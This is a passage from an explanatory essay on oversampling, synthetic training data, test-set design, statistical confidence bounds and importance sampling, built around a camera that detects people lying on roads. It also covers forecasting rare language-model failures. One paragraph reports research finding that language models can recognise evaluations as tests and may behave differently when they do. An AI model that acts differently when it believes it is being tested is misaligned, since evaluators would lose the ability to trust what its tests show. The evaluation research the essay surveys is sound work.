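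SMOTE looked more favourable at a fixed alarm threshold, where it raised CatBoost's F1 score from 0.444 to 0.529. The F1 score combines the share of cases found with the share of alarms that are right. Tuning the threshold on the original data instead gave 0.532. Elor and Averbuch-Elor also found that SMOTE looked considerably better when they chose its settings using test data results, as some earlier studies had done.

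Hassanat, Tarawneh and Altarawneh (2026) reached a similar conclusion in a larger comparison, *Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid*. They tested 91 oversampling methods with three classifiers. The median gain in F1 over the best simple alternative (no change, class weights or a tuned threshold) was below 0.01, and calibration worsened in 77–93% of cases.

They also criticise the usual check on artificial cases, which is whether the nearest real case in the training set belongs to the rare class. With SMOTE, that nearest case is often one of the two real cases used to make the artificial one, so the artificial case nearly always passes. Hassanat and colleagues instead generated cases from half of the data and compared them with the other half. On three clinical datasets, 30, 14 and 19 of the 91 methods passed the usual check, but none passed the stricter one.

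This second result is weaker evidence against these methods than the small gains in performance. Hassanat and colleagues call a case invalid if a case with the same features is more likely to belong to the common class, and many real cases are also invalid by this standard. For example, a real person who appears as a dark shape at the edge of the headlights would be invalid, because 100 out of 101 such shapes are bags.

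Their theory also shows why artificial cases complicate the correction of probabilities. Suppose the camera's developer adds 9,900 artificial frames to the 100 real ones. Let f be the share of real rare cases that are of a certain kind, and g the share of artificial ones. For that kind of case, an ideal model's odds rise by a factor of

1 + 99 × g / f

If the generator makes a kind of case as often as it really occurs (g = f), the factor is 100, the same as with repetition. If it makes that kind of case twice as often, the factor is 199, and if it never makes it, the factor is 1. If the factor varies like this, dividing all the odds by 100 would be wrong for most frames.

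Hassanat and colleagues treat any difference between g and f as an error, which is right for a model with ample data. But the camera's developer doesn't know f and has only 20 encounters to estimate it from. A method that uses information from outside the recordings could match f more closely than the recordings do. SMOTE uses no outside information, so its poor results don't show whether simulators can do better.

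### Simulators and generative models

A simulator renders images from models of bodies, clothes, light and roads. It can combine these freely, so it could produce all 240 combinations of posture, light, weather and clothing, most of which the recordings lack. But it can vary only what its makers included, so if nobody modelled a blanket, it can't show a person under one. Hawkins and colleagues point out that every simulation simplifies the world, and they ask developers to identify the gaps and show that these don't matter for safety.

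A generative model learns patterns from a large collection of images and recombines them. Its training images may include sleeping children and unlit roads but no child asleep on an unlit road. If the model can combine the two, it can supply a case missing from the developer's recordings. But it may produce mostly typical images. *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026) describes a test of this. The researchers picked about 50 generated images per method by hand and gave them to classifiers trained only on real images and simple transformations of them. Images that added new variety should have been difficult for these classifiers. The results suggested that the generated images were mostly simplified, typical examples. Picking the images by hand may have contributed to this, since people tend to choose clear ones.

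More varied images also don't guarantee fewer unfamiliar encounters on the road. In the running example, an estimated 60% of future encounters involve unseen types, and synthetic images help with these only if they resemble the types that actually occur.

### When a network learns to recognise the simulator

According to *Data Safety* (2026), developers commonly use generated images to supplement only the scarce class. If the camera's developer does this with 9,900 simulated frames, 99% of the frames that show a person are simulated, and every frame without one is real. A network could then learn to flag a person whenever the image is simulated. On this data, it would miss only the 100 real frames that show a person and raise no false alarms, so its accuracy would be 99.99%. On the road, where every image is real, it would never flag anybody.

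This is a source shortcut, a spurious correlation between the label and the origin of the data. The network can learn it from smoother textures or a missing pattern of sensor noise alone. These cues may be easier to learn than the outline of a body because they extend over the whole image.

*Breaking the Synthetic-Real Domain Shortcut for Training-Free Generative Replay-based Class Incremental Learning* (2026) demonstrates the problem in image classifiers that learn new classes in stages. Real images of the older classes were no longer available, so the classifier trained on generated images of those classes and real images of the newest ones. It could distinguish classes learned in the same stage. But when it had to choose among all the classes, it assigned most real images of older classes to the newest ones, apparently because the images looked real.

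Hawkins and colleagues warn of another danger with almost the same mix of data. In their example, a developer adds images from a realistic simulator, which contain a higher proportion of hazards, and trains a model to separate safe situations from hazardous ones. The model may learn an overly complex boundary that fits the sensor noise in the real images and the rendering artefacts in the simulated ones, instead of the features that make a situation dangerous.

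That is overfitting, which differs from the source shortcut in how a developer can detect and prevent it. An overfitted model does worse on new images even if they come from the same mix of real and simulated data. The source shortcut is a simple rule that works perfectly on new images from that mix, so an ordinary held-out set won't reveal it. Stopping training early can reduce overfitting, but it doesn't help with a shortcut that the network learns in the first few epochs.

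### Removing the shortcut

Developers can counter this by simulating safe scenes too. If they add 9,900 simulated frames without a person, the rule "simulated means person" produces 9,900 false alarms and 100 misses, as many errors as never flagging anybody. The safe scenes should have the same streets, weather and lamps as the dangerous ones, with bags and coats where the people were. The network then has to detect the person to label the simulated frames correctly.

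Simulated frames don't fully solve the problem, because a person appears in half of them but in only one real frame out of 10,000. An ideal model that could tell the sources apart would learn separate probabilities for each, and the simulated frames wouldn't change its answers on real ones. Simulated frames can help only a model that uses the same features for both sources.

Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023), in *From Fake to Real*, proved a related result for datasets in which the class is correlated with something irrelevant, such as the background. Adding synthetic images cannot make the class independent of background and source (real or synthetic) together, because the real images keep their original correlation. They therefore train on balanced synthetic images first and then on real images. Each stage uses only one source, so the network cannot use source to predict the label. This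 raised worst-group accuracy by up to 20% over earlier methods on three datasets. The network can relearn the original correlation from the real images in the second stage, so Qraitem and colleagues combine their method with others, such as oversampling. The camera's developer could likewise use w = 100 in the second stage.

*Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026), a study of CT scans, also supports training on synthetic and real images in separate stages. The researchers had 500 real image slices and 40,000 synthetic ones. When they mixed the two, there were too few real slices to correct the generator's errors. When they trained in stages, the network learned general features from the synthetic slices, then adjusted its decisions on the real ones at a tenth of the learning rate. The study used only one generator and one dataset.

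### Testing for the shortcut

To find out whether a network relies on the source, the developer has to test combinations that are missing from the training data. *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias* describes a test of this kind, in which researchers added geometric shapes to the backgrounds of dog photographs so that each shape went with one class. An ordinary network had an F1 score of 0.926 on test images with the same shapes, but only 0.419 when the shapes were removed. The researchers also tested images in which the shapes matched the wrong class.

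The equivalent test for the camera uses people and empty roads from both sources. The real people have to come from encounters that the network didn't train on. These invented results show what the developer might find.

| Test frames | Flagged by a network with the shortcut | Flagged by a network without it |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with a person | 99% | 97% |
| Real, with a person | 5% | 80% |
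| Simulated, without a person | 70% | 0.5% |
| Real, without a person | 0.001% | 0.05% |

The third row is the stronger evidence of the shortcut, because a network that raises the alarm on most simulated empty roads is responding to the simulation itself. Poor detection of real people alone would not show the shortcut, since it could also mean that the simulated people don't look like real ones.

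The developer can check for a possible cue before training the detector. *AI alignment in medical imaging* describes training a separate network to tell 2,500 real images from 2,500 synthetic ones. All of them showed healthy patients, so the network couldn't use signs of disease. The camera's developer would similarly use only images of empty roads. An accuracy well above 50% shows that a cue exists, but the detector might not use it. An accuracy near 50% makes a cue less likely, but another network might still find one.

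### Results on real roads

Many studies of synthetic driving data, such as Liu and colleagues' *OpenLongTail*, also test in simulation. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026), a survey, warns that generators steered towards dangerous scenes can produce implausible ones, and that gains on synthetic events may not reduce risk on real roads. Tests on real recordings are therefore more convincing.

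In one of the more detailed comparisons, *RoboTron-Sim*, researchers added 47,553 samples from the simulator CARLA to 28,130 real ones, so 63% of the training data was simulated. They tested the model on real recordings by comparing its planned path with the path the car had taken. A "collision" means the planned path would have hit something. The hard conditions were night, rain and turns.

| Training data | Path error, easy conditions | Collisions, easy | Path error, hard conditions | Collisions, hard |
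|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 0.61 m | 0.56% | 1.29 m | 1.77% |
| Real, plus simulation in real proportions | 0.52 m | 0.50% | 1.07 m | 1.74% |
| Real, plus simulation of harder cases | 0.55 m | 0.54% | 0.67 m | 0.96% |

Simulating more of the hard conditions nearly halved collisions in those conditions, while simulating all conditions in their usual proportions hardly changed them. But the model was unusually weak to begin with. VAD, an older planner, had a path error of only 0.88 m in hard conditions without simulated data and 0.87 m with it. The size of the gain therefore depends heavily on the model.

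The gap between simulated and real images was also large. The model had an average path error of 1.24 m when trained on simulated data alone, compared with 0.72 m when trained on real data alone. Much of the gap came from the cameras, which sit in different positions on the simulated and real cars. For the model trained on both, adding an input that marked each sample as real or simulated reduced the error from 0.91 to 0.86 m. Adding the camera geometry as well reduced it to 0.56 m.

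These results concern conditions that are present but underrepresented in the real training set, which had 3,385 night samples and 5,582 rainy ones. The simulated set also covered 13 types of rare event, such as jaywalking pedestrians and sudden lane changes, but the paper shows the model's behaviour on rare events only in example pictures.

*SynthDrive* (2025) reports a smaller gain on particular rare objects. It added about 40,000 simulated A-frame signs and 20,000 warning tripods, equal to roughly 20% of the real training data. Average precision on the rare categories, which reflects both missed objects and false detections, rose by 3.5%.

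Developers can also use artificial data for a place where they have no recordings. *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026) uses a digital copy of a real area to guide an image generator. The table shows how well two detectors did on real images from that area, measured by mean average precision.

| Training data | First detector | Second detector |
|---|---|---|
| Real, same area | 48.8 | 55.2 |
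| Real, other areas | 40.0 | 50.6 |
| Synthetic, without the digital copy | 29.4 | 34.4 |
| Synthetic, with the digital copy | 45.5 | 49.1 |
| Synthetic with the copy, plus real from other areas | 51.0 | 55.8 |

Synthetic images based on the area itself were far more useful than the others, although there were also more of them, which may explain part of the difference. Combining them with real recordings from elsewhere gave the best results. This is good evidence that synthetic data can fill a gap if the generator has accurate information about what is missing. A map and some reconstruction can supply that information for a new district, but the developer may not have it for an unfamiliar type of accident.

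### Results on real patients

In medicine, the gains on rare classes are mostly modest. *Synthetic Image Oversampling for Rare-Class Representation Learning in Deep Facial Phenotyping* (2026) tested the recognition of medical conditions from photographs of faces. Adding synthetic images raised average per-class accuracy on real images from 87.2% to 89.2%. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because there were only three training runs and the standard deviations were about one point. In another comparison, accuracy rose from 64.0% to 69.4%. The best amount of synthetic data for average per-class accuracy was different from the best amount for overall accuracy, so the developer still has to decide how much the rare classes matter.

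The study also compared its 1,727 synthetic images with the 558 real test images and found no duplicates. This is a sensible precaution, because a generator that had memorised test images could reproduce them in the synthetic training images. But as the study acknowledges, finding no duplicates doesn't prove that the generator's own training data were independent of the test set.

*Synthetic bone marrow images augment real samples* describes an experiment in which researchers trained leukaemia classifiers, replacing the real training images with synthetic ones in steps of 10%. Accuracy on real patients remained stable as the synthetic share grew. This suggests that generated images can preserve most of what a classifier needs, which is useful where privacy limits the sharing of patient data. The experiment does not show that generated images add variety the real ones lack.

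### Types with no real training examples

*M4World* comes closest to testing a type of case that is nearly absent from real data. It studies trucks loaded with trees, whose branches hide almost the whole vehicle from behind. The researchers found fewer than five clips of such trucks in hundreds of thousands of hours of driving. They fine-tuned their generator on an equal mix of these clips and ordinary driving, which itself oversamples the trucks. They then generated 500 clips and added them to 50,000 real ones.

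A detector trained only on the real clips found 1.0% of the trucks in the test set. Adding the generated clips to its training data raised this to 69.7% and hardly changed its performance on ordinary objects (66.7 and 66.8 mean average precision).

This is a large improvement for such a small addition, but the test set had only 99 labelled boxes. A single truck can account for dozens of boxes in successive frames, and with so few known clips, the test may include only a handful of trucks. The paper does not state whether the same trucks were used to tune the generator. If they were, the detector may have learned to recognise those trucks in new surroundings instead of trucks with trees in general. The researchers also didn't compare adding the generated clips with repeating the few real ones, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from new variety.

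A developer can get a larger test by treating a common type of case as rare. For example, they could remove all but a few real cyclists from the training data, add simulated ones and test on thousands of real ones. Hassanat and colleagues use a similar method for tables of measurements, hiding real cases before generating artificial ones and then comparing the two. The result would show how well the simulator can replace missing recordings of cyclists. It would probably be too optimistic for people lying on the road, because the simulator's makers have had far more real cyclists to copy. The developer should also train a network with the few remaining real examples repeated, to check that the simulated cyclists do more than increase cyclists' share of the training data.

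## The test set that follows the real world

Whether the camera's developer repeats rare frames or simulates new ones, the network trains on data in which people lie on the road far more often than they really do. To find out how the network will perform in traffic, the developer needs a representative test set, which is held-out data that follows the operating distribution. This set measures false alarms well but missed detections poorly, because it contains few people lying on the road. The developer therefore also needs a stress test set, which is held-out data filled with difficult or rare cases.

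### Precision at the real base rate

Suppose the network flags 95% of the frames that show a person lying on the road (its sensitivity, s) and 1% of the frames that don't (its false-alarm rate, f). Precision is the share of alarms that are genuine. With a base rate of π,

precision = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

The table applies this to two test sets.

| | Balanced test set | Representative test set |
|---|---|---|
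| Frames with a person | 10,000 | 100 |
| Frames without one | 10,000 | 999,900 |
| Correct alarms | 9,500 | 95 |
| False alarms | 100 | 9,999 |
| Precision | 99% | 0.94% |
| Accuracy | 97% | 99% |

Both columns come from the same network. On the balanced set nearly every alarm is correct, but on the road more than 99 in 100 would be false. At ten frames a second, a false-alarm rate of 1% means 360 false alarms an hour. Accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, because it is slightly higher on the representative set.

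For half of the alarms to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or one in 10,500 ordinary frames. The balanced set has only 10,000 ordinary frames, which is too few to check that. A network that good would raise one false alarm on average and often none, but many networks with two or three times its false-alarm rate would also raise one or none.

A balanced test can still be useful, because the formula converts its results to any base rate once s and f are known. The conversion works only if the frames within each class are typical of that class. If the developer filled the ordinary half with rubbish bags and discarded coats, f will be far higher than in normal traffic, and the calculated precision will be too low.

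Research on language models provides some evidence that representative tests predict real behaviour better than adversarial ones. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) simulated everyday use of models to estimate how often they would misbehave after release. These estimates were better than baselines that used adversarially selected user traffic. Models also classified the simulated conversations as tests about as often as they did real traffic. They can generally recognise traditional evaluations as tests, and may behave differently when they do.

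### What a test without misses can prove

Suppose the million frames in the representative set include 20 new encounters, and the network detects the person in every one. If its true miss rate is m and the encounters are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − m)²⁰. A network with a true miss rate of 5% would get this result 36% of the time, so it is weak evidence of a low miss rate.

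To get an upper bound with 95% confidence, the developer finds the miss rate at which n encounters without a miss would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With n = 20, the bound is 13.9%. Treating the 100 frames as independent would wrongly give 3%. The table shows how slowly the bound falls as the test set grows, assuming 20 encounters per million frames.

| Encounters without a miss | Miss rate is below (95% confidence) | Representative frames needed |
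|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 1 million |
| 59 | 5% | 3 million |
| 299 | 1% | 15 million |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 150 million |

These figures are minimums because they assume the network never misses. A single miss raises the requirement for a 1% bound from 299 encounters to 473, or about 24 million frames. A good network can also fail the test by chance. If its true miss rate is 0.5%, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 encounters without a miss.

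### The same problem in road miles

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same formula to whole cars. They calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety with 95% confidence. They compared the cars with human drivers in the United States, who had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

| Aim of the test | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
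|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Have an 80% chance of detecting a rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The second row is easy to reproduce. With x failures, the margin of error is about 1.96/√x of the estimate, so a margin of 20% requires 96 failures. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, it takes 8.8 billion miles to reach 96 deaths. A safer car would have to travel further to reach the same number.

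A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and 400 years to cover the 8.8 billion. Fleets have grown since then, and the 2,895 cars in the school bus inquiry, driven continuously at the same speed, would need about five months and 14 years. Driving 275 million miles is now practical, but the software would change many times in 14 years, and miles driven by an old version may be weak evidence about a new one. The human benchmark also changes. Kalra and Paddock note that it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

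They conclude that test driving alone cannot demonstrate safety with respect to deaths and injuries. Their figures for crashes are more encouraging, since a few million miles without a crash would be enough for the first test. Representative testing therefore works for fairly common outcomes, but not for the rare ones that led the developer to oversample.

### A separate test for rare cases

Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021) point out in *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models* that an average test score, like the average training loss, gives no extra weight to rare cases or severe mistakes. Even a large representative test set has this weakness. The average also ignores context, so a missed stop sign counts the same whether the junction is empty or full of cyclists.

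Rostamzadeh and colleagues recommend adding tests for particular corner cases and ranking failures by severity. They base this on unit testing in software, where programmers check a small piece of code against failures they have anticipated. They offer no experiments, but the table of encounters supports their advice. The developer needs 299 encounters with people lying on roads for a 1% bound, and doesn't have to test 15 million frames to get them if targeted collection can find such cases more efficiently.

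Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, define a good test set as one that exposes defects. Their process looks for gaps in the test data, such as missing combinations of conditions, and adds images to fill them. If measured performance drops, the new images have exposed a weakness. This happened in both of their case studies, on recognising stop signs and finding railway tracks in images. They also warn that software that looks for missing combinations may suggest improbable ones, such as sunshine with snow and a rainbow.

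A developer who keeps only the images that lower the score can find defects but cannot measure how common they are. Suppose two networks each miss 10% of 1,000 encounters, with 40 misses in common. On a test set of the 100 encounters that the first network missed, its miss rate is 100% and the second network's is 40%, although the two networks are equally good. A fair measurement requires choosing encounters by their conditions, such as an unlit road, and not by whether the current network fails on them.

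In *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems*, Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026) try to select one set of cases from a very large study of everyday driving that both resembles real driving and covers high-risk corner cases. Separate sets are simpler to interpret, because the developer can see which kind of data produced each result.

### Combining results by stratum

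A stratum is a part of the test data whose cases share a condition. Suppose the stress test set has 400 encounters, most of them on unlit roads because the developer expected trouble there.

| Stratum | Encounters in the test | Misses | Miss rate | Share of real encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lit road | 100 | 2 | 2% | 70% |
| Unlit road | 300 | 60 | 20% | 30% |

The raw miss rate is 62 out of 400, or 15.5%, but this reflects the developer's choice of encounters. Every real encounter belongs to exactly one stratum, so the real miss rate is the average of the rates in the strata, weighted by their real shares W:

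m = W₁m₁ + W₂m₂ = 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 20% = 7.4%

The standard error follows from the number of encounters in each stratum:

√( W₁² × m₁(1 − m₁)/n₁ + W₂² × m₂(1 − m₂)/n₂ ) = 1.2 percentage points

The developer should report the separate rates as well as the 7.4% average, because someone deciding whether the car may drive on country roads at night needs to know the 20% rate for those conditions.

The weights also have to be right. If 60% of real encounters happen on unlit roads instead of the assumed 30%, the miss rate is 12.8%. The error is the mistake in the share times the difference between the miss rates, 0.3 × 18 = 5.4 points, which is more than four times the standard error. More stress tests would not reduce it, because the shares have to come from other data, such as representative recordings or police reports. A type of encounter missing from the stress test is a worse problem, because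 there is no measured miss rate to weight.

The developer can combine misses and false alarms in the same way. Let c be the harm of a miss, measured in false alarms. The expected harm per frame is

H = π × c × m + (1 − π) × f

If the developer assumes a base rate that is too high by δ, the estimate is wrong by

δ × (c × m − f)

In the invented comparison of values of w, the network with w = 100 missed 10% of the frames containing a person and raised false alarms on 0.052% of the others. The table shows what happens if the real base rate is twice the assumed one.

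| Harm of a miss | H if π = 0.0001 | H if π = 0.0002 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain error rate) | 0.00053 | 0.00054 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.0105 | 0.0205 | 95% |

The unweighted error rate hardly depends on the base rate, because nearly all the errors are false alarms. When misses are weighted by the harm they cause, an error in the base rate produces an almost proportional error in the result. Precision depends on the base rate just as strongly. For the detector with 95% sensitivity, it would rise from 0.94% to about 1.9% if the base rate doubled.

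A million representative frames give only a rough estimate of the base rate. With 20 encounters, the 95% interval for the expected number runs from about 12 to 31, so the true rate could easily be 50% higher than the estimate. A more precise estimate requires many more hours of driving, although people would have to label only the encounters, not every frame.

### Importance sampling and accelerated tests

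Weighting by stratum is a simple form of importance sampling, which lets a tester choose how often each situation occurs and then correct for that choice. If situation x has probability P(x) in real traffic and q(x) in the test, the tester gives each crash the weight P(x)/q(x) and averages over all tests, counting those without a crash as zero. On average, the result equals the crash rate in real traffic, because q(x) × P(x)/q(x) = P(x).

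Suppose another driver has a 1 in 10,000 chance of cutting in at a certain moment, and half of those cut-ins cause a crash. The true crash rate is 0.00005, and 10,000 ordinary tests would include one cut-in on average. If the simulator raises that chance to 1 in 10, the same number of tests produces about 1,000 cut-ins and 500 crashes. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.1 = 0.001, so the estimate is 500 × 0.001 / 10,000 = 0.00005, which matches the true rate.

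*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to traffic in which every vehicle can act every tenth of a second. Most simulated vehicles behave like the drivers in recorded traffic. At selected moments, a neural network changes the probability that one nearby vehicle makes a dangerous move. The weight of a test is the product of the weights at each step. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier version that used handmade rules to choose these moments.

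Feng and colleagues trained the network only on moments when a crash was near, discarding more than 99% of all time steps. This applies the argument that uneventful driving mostly adds noise to the gradient.

They tested a simulated car over 400 metres of two-lane motorway:

| | Natural traffic | Accelerated test |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per test, before weighting | 0.000000158 | 0.00321 |
| Tests needed for a margin of error of 30% | 190 million | 91,000 |

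Crashes were about 20,000 times as common in the accelerated test, but the number of tests needed fell only by a factor of about 2,100, because some crashes had much larger weights than others. With equal weights, about 9,400 tests would have been enough for that precision. Because the estimate depended heavily on the few crashes with large weights, the team needed roughly ten times as many.

To check the method, the team ran 234 million tests in natural traffic. The weighted crash rates matched the rates from these tests for each type of crash, within the precision of the tests, as did the results for crash severity and near misses. The team then drove a real car among virtual vehicles on two test tracks. This took 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with an estimated 25 million and 21 million in natural traffic.

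Importance sampling works only if the tester knows the skew, meaning both P and q. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the tester believes, the true crash rate in the earlier example is twice the estimate, however many tests the tester runs. An accelerated test therefore still needs a good record of ordinary traffic.

The test must also give some probability to every situation that could cause a crash in reality. If the simulated vehicles never brake suddenly, crashes caused by sudden braking contribute nothing to the estimate, and nothing in the results shows that they are missing. A very small probability is nearly as bad, because the situation will probably not come up, and if it does, its huge weight will make the estimate jump. Feng and colleagues had a related problem when they trained their network by a more common method. Crashes became more frequent during training, which looked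 like progress, but the resulting test underestimated the true crash rate.

Their estimates mainly cover the movements of surrounding vehicles and the shape of the road. They suggest adding other factors, such as weather, but that would require large-scale data on how often each occurs. The estimates don't cover a crash caused by the camera failing to recognise a person in dark clothing, so the factor of 2,100 does not apply to the developer's problem. The developer could use the same weights on recorded encounters, but only with a trustworthy estimate of how often each kind occurs.

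### Leakage between training and test data

All these calculations assume that the network has not seen the test cases. Oversampling makes it easy to violate this assumption by accident, a mistake called leakage.

Suppose the developer makes 100 copies of each of the 100 rare frames, then sets aside a random fifth of the enlarged dataset for testing. On average, 20 copies of each frame end up in the test set and 80 in the training set. The chance that all the copies of a frame end up in the test set is 0.2¹⁰⁰, effectively zero, so the network trains on every person in the test and can pass by memorising them. If it recognises 99% of the people it has trained on and 70% of new ones, it will score 99% on the test.

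The same mistake distorts the base rate. Rare cases make up 0.99% of this test set instead of 0.01%, so a detector with 95% sensitivity and a 1% false-alarm rate appears to have 49% precision. Its precision on the road is 0.94%.

Splitting the original frames before oversampling keeps copies of the same frame from ending up in both the training and test sets, but different frames from one encounter can still end up in both. Software that removes duplicates will probably miss these, because the car moves between frames. Running SMOTE before splitting also leaks information from the test set into training, because some artificial training cases will lie on a line between a training case and a test case.

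It is safe to oversample the training part only after whole encounters have been assigned to training or testing. The developer may need to split the data by larger units. Two people lying outside the same bar on different nights are separate encounters, but a network can learn that the bar's doorway means an alarm. Keeping each street or district entirely in training or entirely in testing prevents this. The same applies to ordinary frames, since a bag that lies on the verge all week can appear in hundreds of them.

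The original recordings contain only 20 encounters, so a strict split that sets aside a fifth leaves four for testing. If the network misses none of the four, that shows only that its miss rate is below 53%. Leaving out each encounter in turn, as with the unique types, uses all 20 for testing, but it measures the training procedure more than any one network, since each of the 20 networks has trained on slightly different data.

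Information from the test set can also leak into development when the developer uses it to choose between models. Suppose the developer trains ten networks with different values of w, all with a true miss rate of 10%, and tests each on the same 20 encounters. Each network has a 12% chance of missing nobody. If their errors were independent, there would be a 73% chance that at least one got a perfect score, and the developer would choose it. The developer therefore needs one held-out set for choosing w and the threshold, and another for the final test. If a failure in the final test leads the developer to add training data, that encounter can't be used to test the next version.

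Encounters that the cars record after training provide a useful check on the test result. If detection falls from 99% on the test set to 70% on these encounters, leakage is a likely explanation, although a change in the roads or the season could also contribute.

### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

Developers of language models face an extreme version of the problem, because a test may have a thousand requests while a popular model receives billions a day. If a model answers all 900 requests in a test safely, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.33%. At that rate, it would fail about 300 times in 90,000 requests.

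In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each request. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request once and comply on another attempt. They call the chance that a request produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability, p. These probabilities differ between requests even when all 900 answers are safe, and the highest ones show how close the model came to failing.

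They convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. For the most dangerous requests, extreme value theory (the statistics of maxima) suggests a straight line. If one request in n has a score of ψ or more, then

ln(1/n) = aψ + b

The team fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extends the line to a larger n. Along this line, −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the most dangerous request in 100 has p = 0.000001 and the most dangerous in 1,000 has p = 0.0001. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Two more tenfold increases in n bring it to 6.1 and then 4.1, so the forecast for the most dangerous request in 100,000 is p = 0.017.

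To test this, the team generated 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then used a small set of requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a larger set. When they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all combinations of set sizes, forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a curve to all the scores instead of the highest ten, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

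These are good results for such a long extrapolation, but some forecasts were far off. The average error over all combinations was a factor of 50. If 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, the geometric mean error of the rest must have been a factor of at least 3,000. Most of these errors concerned tiny probabilities, since the average absolute errors were all below 0.02. A developer who wants to know whether anyone will obtain a recipe should still be cautious about a reassuring forecast.

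The larger sets were at most a thousand times the size of the smaller ones, far short of billions of requests. In most of these experiments, the team also measured the probability of one specific harmful answer or keyword, which is quick to calculate but misses other ways of giving the same information.

The method also assumes that test requests and real requests come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the two distributions differ, and they note that people who want harmful answers adapt to the model. A skewed test set of the most worrying requests would therefore give a forecast that applies only if real requests are all like these. To adjust that forecast for normal use, the developer would need to know what share of real requests are that worrying.

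*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reaches rare failures another way, by applying importance sampling to a single request. It samples from unsafe versions of a model, made by altering the model's internal signals, which produce harmful answers more often. It then weights those answers to estimate the original model's rate. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of around 0.0001. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would have only a 5% chance of including even one harmful answer.

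Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of a rare failure in stages. They send a model random prompts, keep those with the most severe results, generate variations that are at least as severe, and repeat. If each stage keeps the worst tenth, and a fifth of the prompts reach the target severity after three stages, the estimated probability that a random prompt does so is 0.1³ × 0.2 = 0.0002. They used the method on 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to estimate how often prompts cause extremely long answers, in some cases with only 200 evaluations.

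Eshra and colleagues drew their prompts from an artificial distribution that they built from another model's vocabulary. They therefore describe their probabilities as a way to compare models under the same conditions, not as estimates of how often users will see the behaviour. Simulated deployment follows real use, but they point out that it loses precision when failures become rare enough.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes the model, rather than changing the forecasting method, so that forecasts of the model's most extreme risk scores become more accurate. This could make it easier to decide whether to release the model, but a predictable failure rate can still be high.

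The camera's developer could borrow the method of measuring how close each case came to failure. Twenty people with scores far above the alarm threshold are better evidence than 20 who barely crossed it. Extrapolating from the lowest scores would be much less reliable, because the ten most difficult of 20 encounters are half the data and are weak evidence about the extremes. The lowest scores are more useful for deciding what to record next. If the three lowest all belong to people on unlit roads, the developer should look for more encounters there before trusting any forecast.

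## What standards and regulators ask of training and test data

The camera's developer now has a training set in which people lie on the road far more often than in real traffic, a representative test set in which they are as rare as in real traffic, and a stress test set filled with such cases. Whoever approves the camera will want to know why the proportions vary. Official texts differ on what each set should contain.

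*Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* (Liu and Yu, 2026) describes a 2022 guideline from China's medical-device regulator, the NMPA, for devices that use AI. AMLAS, the University of York's method for building a safety argument about a learned component, is voluntary guidance aimed mainly at autonomous systems. Article 10 of the EU AI Act, *Data and Data Governance*, is law, but its requirements do not apply yet.

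| | Training data | Data for choosing settings | Final test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese guideline, as Liu and Yu describe it | Balanced | Real proportions | Real proportions, plus a stress test if applicable |
| AMLAS | Balanced | Balanced | Extra weight on realistic cases likely to cause trouble |
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Sufficiently representative | Sufficiently representative | Sufficiently representative |

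### Balanced training and realistic testing in China

Liu and Yu list the rule on proportions among the regulator's measures against bias, since a device trained on few cases of an uncommon disease may miss that disease. The 2022 guideline replaced an earlier set of review points for deep-learning software, *深度学习辅助决策医疗器械软件审评要点*, which already focused on data quality, how well an algorithm generalises and the risks of clinical use.

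The requirement for a realistic tuning set (the data used to choose settings) makes sense because a balanced set would hide most of the false alarms the device will raise in use. The manufacturer can still skew the training data, then use the realistic tuning set to correct the effect on the device's decisions.

The meaning of "balanced" is less clear, because Liu and Yu give no ratio and don't say whether the balance concerns diseases, groups of patients or hospitals. For the camera, equal classes would require w = 9,999, but that value was not the best choice under either view of the harms in the invented comparison of five networks. A manufacturer could argue that a milder skew such as w = 100 is balanced enough, but would have to support that with test results.

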